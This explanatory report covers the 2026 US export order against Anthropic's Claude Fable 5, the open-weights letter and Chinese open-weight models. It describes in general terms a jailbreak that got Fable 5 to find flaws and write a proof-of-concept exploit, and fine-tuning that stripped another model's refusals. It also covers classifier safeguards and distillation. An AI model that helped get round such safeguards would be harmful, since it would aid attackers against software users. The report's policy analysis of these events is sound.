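# Anthropic, the 2026 Open-Weights Letter and the Fable 5 Export Order

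## Open and closed models, and the events of 2026 in order

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, to cut foreign nationals off from its newest model, Claude Fable 5, over a weakness in the model's safeguards. Anthropic objected, calling the weakness narrow. In July it declined to sign an open letter in which Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies asked Washington not to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Critics saw a contradiction. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* says that Anthropic in June and the signatories in July made the same argument, that restricting a capable model takes it away from people who obey the rules but leaves the capability in circulation.

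The letter appeared on Friday 24 July, and Anthropic did not respond publicly until Monday 27 July, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply. He wrote that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models, and Axios led its report, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), with that denial. He still did not sign the letter. Later that week, Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as the only frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models) to have declined to sign. On 2 August, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted that Anthropic's name was still missing.

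### What a developer gives up with the weights

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run and alter the model. A closed model's developer keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service the developer controls, such as a website, an app or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another). Claude is closed, and Anthropic, like its largest rivals, OpenAI and Google, depends on selling access to closed models. An open-weight model's developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

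People often call such models "open source", which overstates what the developer has shared. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most releases leave out the training data and the code that produced the model. They work at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that releases open models, so they have little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks of openness. The drawbacks they describe are mostly losses of control.

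A developer that keeps the weights can watch how people use its model. Anthropic stores all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days and searches it for attacks, including those spread over many requests, according to its 9 June launch post. The developer can also suspend the accounts of users it catches misusing the model, and it can change the safeguards for everyone at once. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's protections in June, Anthropic trained a new filter and applied it to every user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms in ordinary coding work. Finally, the developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic received the government's order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the shutdown of Fable 5 for all customers the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive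 to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Once the weights are public, the original developer cannot see who runs the model or trace misuse to anyone, and it has no accounts to suspend. A fix reaches only those who choose to install it. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. This can remove the model's refusals, and one person can then share the altered copy with many others. Even fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards unintentionally.

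The gap is narrower in practice. Running and fine-tuning the largest models takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the added risk at the frontier. The developer of a closed model sees the traffic but often knows little about what its customers do with the answers.

Both sides of the July dispute accept that, in the words of Nvidia's letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), "once released, the weights are beyond the original developer's control." In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei gave this as his reason for thinking that open-weight models may carry more risk. The two sides disagree about how much this loss of control should count against the benefits of open weights. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines can keep its data there, adapt the model to its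 needs and keep using it if the supplier changes its mind. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, which some safety research requires. The signatories added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

The shutdown in June is evidence for both views. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software lost it overnight, which could not have happened with a model whose weights were already on their own servers. But if the danger had been as serious as the government feared, shutting the model off for everyone would have been the right response, and that is possible only with a closed model.

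### Jailbreaks, classifiers and distillation

Some of a model's safeguards are in its weights, because the developer has trained it to decline dangerous requests. Others run separately, such as safety classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one of them flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without the classifiers.

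A jailbreak is a technique that gets past these safeguards, usually by wording a request in an unusual way. How serious it is depends on what it unblocks. Anthropic's classifiers block many requests that are probably innocent, as a safety margin, and Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only those. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said it doubts that anyone can make a model proof against all jailbreaks.

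These grades are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic was a party to the dispute in which it used them. It acknowledged on 30 June that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and it had started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft's first criterion is how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, allow. Anthropic's case in June centred on this marginal capability. It said that other public models could find the same software flaws without any jailbreak.

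Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. It needs much less computing power than training from scratch. The letter's signatories defend it as a standard technique and distinguish it from "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". Amodei objects to industrial-scale distillation by Chinese companies. A company can distil a closed model and then publish the new model's weights without the original's safeguards. The White House has accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of distilling Fable to build Kimi K3, the open-weight model whose debut prompted the July letter.

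### Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and Project Glasswing

Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, more than OpenAI, and its products rank at or near the top of most independent tests. It did not put its strongest model of the spring, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. On 7 April, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*, it gave a group of technology and security firms access to the model, which was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company feared it would make large cyberattacks more likely.

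That programme, Project Glasswing, lets participants use the model, without receiving its weights, to find and repair weaknesses in their own software before attackers with comparable tools can exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By early June participants had found over 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, which first had to meet its security requirements. Four of the launch partners (CrowdStrike, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Nvidia) were later among the first 25 signatories of the open-weights letter, so they evidently saw no conflict between using a restricted model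 and defending open ones.

When Anthropic announced the expansion on 2 June, it wrote that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to offer such capabilities to the public and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. A week later, after what it described as months of work, it judged that its safeguards were strong enough and launched two models. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at first only Glasswing participants could use it. The two products therefore differ in their safeguards, which a developer can maintain only while it keeps the weights private.

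### Export controls and "deemed exports"

The government used export law to stop both models. Export controls restrict who can receive or use a technology, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). They apply inside the country as well as at its borders. The Code of Federal Regulations, *15 C.F.R. § 734.13*, defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export because the rule treats it as an export to that person's country of nationality. A Californian company that shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer in its own office may need the same licence as if it had sent the design to India.

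The ordinary deemed-export rule exempts foreign nationals who are permanent residents or have certain protected statuses, according to *What is a deemed export?* from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues the licences. Anthropic described the June order as covering any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, and mentioned no such exemption. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked access for everyone.

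Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A person who asks Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the weights or source code, so it is not obvious that the ordinary definition covers the exchange. The firm still advised caution, warning that a deemed export could occur whenever a foreign employee used a restricted model, even indirectly through company software that forwards requests to it.

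### February to August 2026

Anthropic's troubles with Washington had begun in the winter, over military use of Claude. The company would support lawful uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, as it explained in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk, a label that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) covers both decisions. The Pentagon formally notified the company a week later, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), published in September,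 reports that two federal courts have since ruled in opposite directions on parallel versions of the label, with the later ruling favouring the Pentagon.

Meanwhile, the White House was working on a gentler way to vet new models. In an executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. The section on the framework rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department's order took Fable 5 off the market by another legal route. The model stayed off until 1 July, when Bove (2026) reported its return in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A White House official told Semafor that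 the framework was finished on time. On 4 August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies had reviewed it in Washington that day, but that the administration had no plans to publish it.

| Date (2026) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's products; the Pentagon declares the company a supply chain risk | Bloomberg |
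| 5 March | The Pentagon says it has formally notified Anthropic of the designation | Bloomberg |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | Nolan |
| 2 June | Trump orders a voluntary testing framework within 60 days | Federal Register |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models; Anthropic switches them off for everyone and protests | Anthropic |
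| 15 June | About 100 cybersecurity leaders ask the government to reverse the order | The Next Web |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls | The Hacker News |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Bove |
| 24 July | Twenty-five organisations publish the open-weights letter | Nvidia |
| 25–26 July | OpenAI, Google and SpaceX add their names | The Next Web |
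| 27 July | Amodei publishes his reply and does not sign | Anthropic |
| 1 August | Deadline for the testing framework, which officials meet | Semafor |
| 4 August | Companies review the framework in Washington; the White House keeps it private | Forlini |

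## The June order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June and had switched it off by about 10 p.m. on Friday 12 June. A person close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the launch date several times and that they had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had received explicit approval. In the same article, an administration official complained that the company had released the model knowing a jailbreak could happen. Anthropic had publicly admitted at the launch that a jailbreak was possible.

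### Distrust over Mythos

Officials were already unhappy about who was using the restricted Mythos model. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post report, the administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations that were to receive Mythos. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK Telecom said the suspicion had no basis.

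The White House told Axios it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, over a foreign organisation's access to Mythos. A person close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecoms firm without being threatened. The Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 was on sale. If so, the jailbreak gave officials an occasion to impose controls they were already considering.

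### Amazon's warning and the calls of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak. Their prompts got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, known as a proof of concept. Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

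It is not clear whether Amazon volunteered the information. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy mentioned the finding on a call with the White House about something else, and that officials sent him to Bessent. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico that the administration had asked the company for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. According to Axios, at least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning. Their names and what they reported are not public.

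Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest account of the government's side. Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met on Friday morning. The administration ran Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt that it had "proof". Amodei then argued on three calls that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a broad jailbreak. Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, urged him to withdraw the model and work with the government on a fix. He asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing it, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

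People close to Anthropic denied that anyone had begged. In their account, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat it did not describe. These versions could both fit the timeline, because the deadline passed at 2:30 and the order did not arrive until 5:21, leaving time for an ultimatum and hours of argument.

The accounts conflict more seriously over whether Anthropic refused to fix the weakness. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his AI "czar", said Amodei had called the jailbreak no serious risk and refused to fix it. A person close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had not refused to fix the problem. Politico described Amodei as disputing the jailbreak's severity and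 asking for time, which one side could have seen as a refusal and the other as a reasonable request.

### A licence for every foreign person

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, an "is informed" letter. BIS, the Commerce bureau that licenses exports, uses these letters to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a licence to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person on American soil. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter, and a breach could bring criminal and civil penalties.

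Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. According to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the letter relied on the export regulations' definition of a foreign person, which excludes lawful residents as well as citizens. The order was therefore somewhat narrower than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggested.

A company can roughly keep a product out of certain countries by checking where its users are. That was not enough here, because the order also covered foreign persons inside the United States. In the same Boston classroom, it allowed an American student to use Fable 5 but not a French student on a visa. Anthropic could not tell the two apart and the order took effect immediately, so the only sure way to exclude every foreign person was to exclude everyone. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

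The shutdown alarmed politicians in allied countries. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals in Britain had been piloting the model. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Bracy quotes both in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, and notes that earlier that month the European Commission had proposed measures to strengthen Europe's own AI and open-source software.

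### What was new in law

Until June, the government had applied AI export controls almost entirely to chips. The Biden administration had extended them to model weights in January 2025, but the Trump administration dropped that rule. Lutnick's letter named two products of one company. It treated the models themselves as the controlled item and using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls both steps novel.

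The claim about remote use is harder to defend. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could reply that a user can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, so access amounts to a transfer. The Harvard essay answers that the deemed-export rule exempts the machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

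The order's reach was another difficulty. Lutnick applied the licence requirement to foreign persons from every country, although one of the two provisions he cited concerns military-intelligence users in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for a worldwide licence requirement on that basis.

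*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) was more sympathetic to the government. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, although he wrote before the letter became public. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer might meet that definition if it helped someone build a cyberweapon. But the order blocked harmless answers too. Rozenshtein argued that to justify this, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

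No one outside the administration had seen its evidence. On 18 June two House Democrats and two House Republicans wrote to Lutnick asking for it, in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked whether the capability that worried him existed in other public models, including open-weight ones, and whether his department had judged them all by the same standard. They also asked whether it had consulted other agencies, as the statute requires. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down, and Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

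### Anthropic's four objections

In a statement published on the evening of the order, Anthropic first said that the finding was narrow. Officials had described the evidence only verbally, but Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

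The statement left out the proof of concept, the part of Amazon's report that was most awkward for Anthropic. The company acknowledged it on 30 June. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5's safeguards, published after the model's return, lists exploit development among the high-risk activities the company means to block. Anthropic nevertheless described everything the technique had produced as routine defensive work. Specialists can defend that description, because a proof of concept also helps a security team understand and repair a flaw, but readers of the June statement could not have known that the description was open to question.

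The second objection was that other models could do the same. On 12 June Anthropic named one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and over the next two weeks it tested more. Anthropic reported that many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. They included GPT-5.5, its own Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. All eight models it tested, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's small, inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single exploit demonstration. An attacker therefore did not need Fable 5 for this particular help, and the order could not stop anyone who had downloaded Kimi K2.7 from using it.

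Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. They show that weaker models could produce what Amazon documented, but not how much more a determined attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic said the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. It also says the underlying model is better than any other at finding and exploiting flaws, which is why officials cared about the abilities behind the safeguards.

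Anthropic's third objection was to the standard that the order implied. It disagreed that a narrow jailbreak was reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic believed that applying this standard across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers." This was an argument about consistency, not a prediction that the order itself would stop the industry. Safeguards everywhere have narrow jailbreaks, so a rule that recalled every model with one would leave providers with no models they could deploy.

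Officials did not accept that they had set such a rule. One told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. On this reading, a narrow jailbreak justifies a recall only when the model itself is exceptionally dangerous. That weakens Anthropic's objection for the models on sale in June. The objection would become stronger again as other developers reached the same level, because their safeguards would have narrow jailbreaks too.

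Anthropic also said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that the June order did not meet that description. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that Amodei had called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" only two days earlier. Officials who had heard him compare the technology's dangers to a nuclear bomb told Politico that his refusal baffled them. Wanting a regulator with published standards is consistent with objecting to a private letter that gives no reasons. But Congress had not created the process Anthropic wanted, and the company did not say what officials should do in the meantime about a danger they believed was urgent.

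### The security experts' letter

Anthropic's second objection soon had outside support. On 14 June, Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, and other security specialists published "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* reported more than 40 signatures that evening. Bracy reported nearly 80 on 15 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported nearly 150 by 16 June. The signatories included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, and Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief responsible AI officer.

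The signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) reported that they said other models could produce the results that had alarmed officials, and named GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet, and the Chinese Kimi 2.7. They put Chinese open-weight models only months behind the best American ones. They argued that removing Fable 5 would therefore deprive defenders of better tools while leaving attackers with good ones. Open-weight companies made the same argument about their own models in July. The signatories asked for regulation based on scientific evidence and a democratic process, with no more restriction than public safety required.

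Stamos told Axios he thought the real danger began when a model could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack. He said Fable 5 could write a proof of concept, but only the Mythos models could turn one into such an attack. He added that no one could give Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it for every security bug. He said Amazon had not claimed otherwise.

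Some critics shared the signatories' aim. SC Media reported that Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, thought the letter's claims contradicted one another. He also pointed out that most defenders could not use Mythos, because Anthropic limited it to Project Glasswing. His point applies more to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5, which anyone could buy until the order.

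Some signatories knew more than others. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, had read Amazon's findings. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the model questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report. Her assessment is better evidence than the number of signatories, though she got the report from Anthropic.

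### The government's case and the question of motive

The administration publicly defended the order by treating the jailbreak as more serious than Anthropic did. Sacks said that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had put the sale of a consumer product before safety. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Politico that officials would never have acted if the company had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. On 15 June, Anthropic's technical staff met government researchers at the Commerce Department, but the order was still in force when the talks ended. Wired's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reported that officials still thought users could disable some of Fable 5's guardrails and reach the stronger abilities of Mythos.

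Albergotti reported, citing a single unnamed source, that the White House acted partly because it also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not identify the group. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the order.

In the fullest account on the record, Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved versions of Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards were too weak for the model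 to stay on sale. However, it is Anthropic's summary of the researchers' view, and strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

Many observers suspected that the order was revenge. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of Claude, and Sacks had called the company "woke". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the order by writing that "every passing day" vindicated his decision to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and a White House official told Axios that the two were completely unrelated.

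The sequence of events partly supports that denial. The warning came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, and security officials had worries about Mythos that did not depend on the Pentagon dispute. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, argued that Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. But personal hostility probably made a settlement harder. Anthropic had brought in a security researcher to assess Amazon's findings, and the administration regarded that researcher as a "radical Democrat". One person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that, if a jailbreak-proof model was impossible, the answer might be a change of attitude that left everyone feeling "safe, secure and happy". This suggests that the administration's concerns were not purely technical.

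### The terms of the reversal

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress" and dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations on an approved list, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 stayed under control even though it was the version with more safeguards. The government could choose who received Mythos 5, but not who bought Fable 5.

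On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He cited a new BIS evaluation of the risk of the models ending up in the wrong hands, and several commitments by Anthropic. According to Cyber Security News (2026), the company had agreed to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious activity involving Fable or Mythos.

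Anthropic described its commitments in more detail the same day. It will give government testers early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with help from its own engineers. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and share its threat reports with them before publication. It also promised computing power for government research and help in drafting a voluntary industry standard. Much of this extended work it had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Anthropic still wanted the rules written into law and applied equally to every frontier developer, which the settlement did not do.

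The technical concession was the new classifier. Its success rate of over 99% applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, not to jailbreaks in general. Anthropic says that in the few cases that get through, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and she was right to the extent that the classifier caused more false alarms in routine coding.

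Anthropic also drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale to give companies and governments a common way to judge future jailbreaks. The scale runs from CJS-0 for informational findings to CJS-4 for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results.

| Axis | What assessors ask | What earns a high score |
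|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | On how many targets or kinds of attack does it work? | One technique works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns it into a working attack? | It needs little skill and few attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | It is already public |

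Assessors may raise the resulting level if they think it understates the danger, for instance because no fix will be available soon, but they may not lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further calculation. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before it was known would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

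The scale thus builds in the argument Anthropic made in June. If Anthropic's tests on other models are right, Amazon's finding would probably score zero for capability gain and rate CJS-0, unless assessors used their discretion to raise the rating. Officials who cared most about the power of the model behind the safeguards would have little reason to accept that result. Each time a developer releases a more capable open-weight model, some jailbreaks of closed models also become less serious on this scale, because attackers can get the same help without a jailbreak.

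## Washington's debate over banning Chinese open-weight models

Sixteen days after the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5, a Chinese company announced a model that developers preferred to Fable 5 for some coding work, and promised to publish the weights. That month senior officials debated sanctions on Chinese AI developers, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them. The signatories of the open-weights letter of 24 July hoped to dissuade the administration from adopting such measures.

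### Kimi K3 and the gap to American models

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and said it would release the weights by 27 July. The company's technical summary, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. The model uses only 104 billion of them at a time, which keeps down the cost of running it. Moonshot still ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

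Early comparisons put K3 close to the best American models. On Arena, where people judge answers without knowing which model wrote them, developers preferred it to every leading American model, including Fable 5, for front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that it tied with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's general text ranking. Such votes measure which answers people like, and are weaker evidence of how reliably a model does long tasks. K3 was not especially cheap, since Moonshot charged about $12 per million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), close to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models.

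*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, found that K3 was well behind the strongest American models in hacking, the ability that had worried officials most in June. One test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models ran code of their choice on the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. It also beat GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking in June.

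The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards were on but did not stop it from attempting attacks. An ordinary user would therefore have faced classifiers on Fable 5 and very little resistance from K3, so the gap in the help that user could get was probably smaller than the gap in scores.

Lutnick played down K3 after seeing the results, and Sacks wrote that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop", according to WIRED. But in September an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, could build complete exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes this finding in a joint report with the House's select committee on China. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb,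 DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog summary of the same report, adds that an estimated $4,400 of work cut the model's refusal rate from about 95% to between 3% and 6%.

### Why American companies use Chinese models

The two committees had spent seven months studying three American companies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on an American provider's machines. One of these versions powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only when an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model. The food delivery company DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 families of Chinese models. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers.

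The committees attribute this to cost, ease of customisation and performance close to the frontier. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Chinese models also made up 41% of the previous year's downloads from the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of how much companies depend on a model, though. Airbnb said American models power the great majority of its AI, according to *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒.

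The June shutdown of Fable 5 gave buyers another reason to want a model that nobody could switch off. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reported that the White House asked OpenAI later that month to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, so the government had now interfered with the newest models of both leading American suppliers. It is hard to tell how many customers changed supplier as a result. Companies were already adopting Chinese models when the House committees opened their investigation in April, so the shutdown did not start the trend, though it may have strengthened it.

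Chinese suppliers can also change their terms, so a company that has downloaded one version of a model cannot count on getting the next. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

### Four measures that stalled in 2025

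Officials had worried about Chinese models since January 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released a cheap and capable one. By that April they were debating whether to bar Americans from DeepSeek's services, according to a New York Times report relayed by Dawn. The Navy and the Pentagon banned their staff from using DeepSeek, according to Axios' *The U.S. government is treating DeepSeek better than Anthropic* (2026). Restricting private companies was harder, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relies on unnamed sources, describes four ways officials considered doing it.

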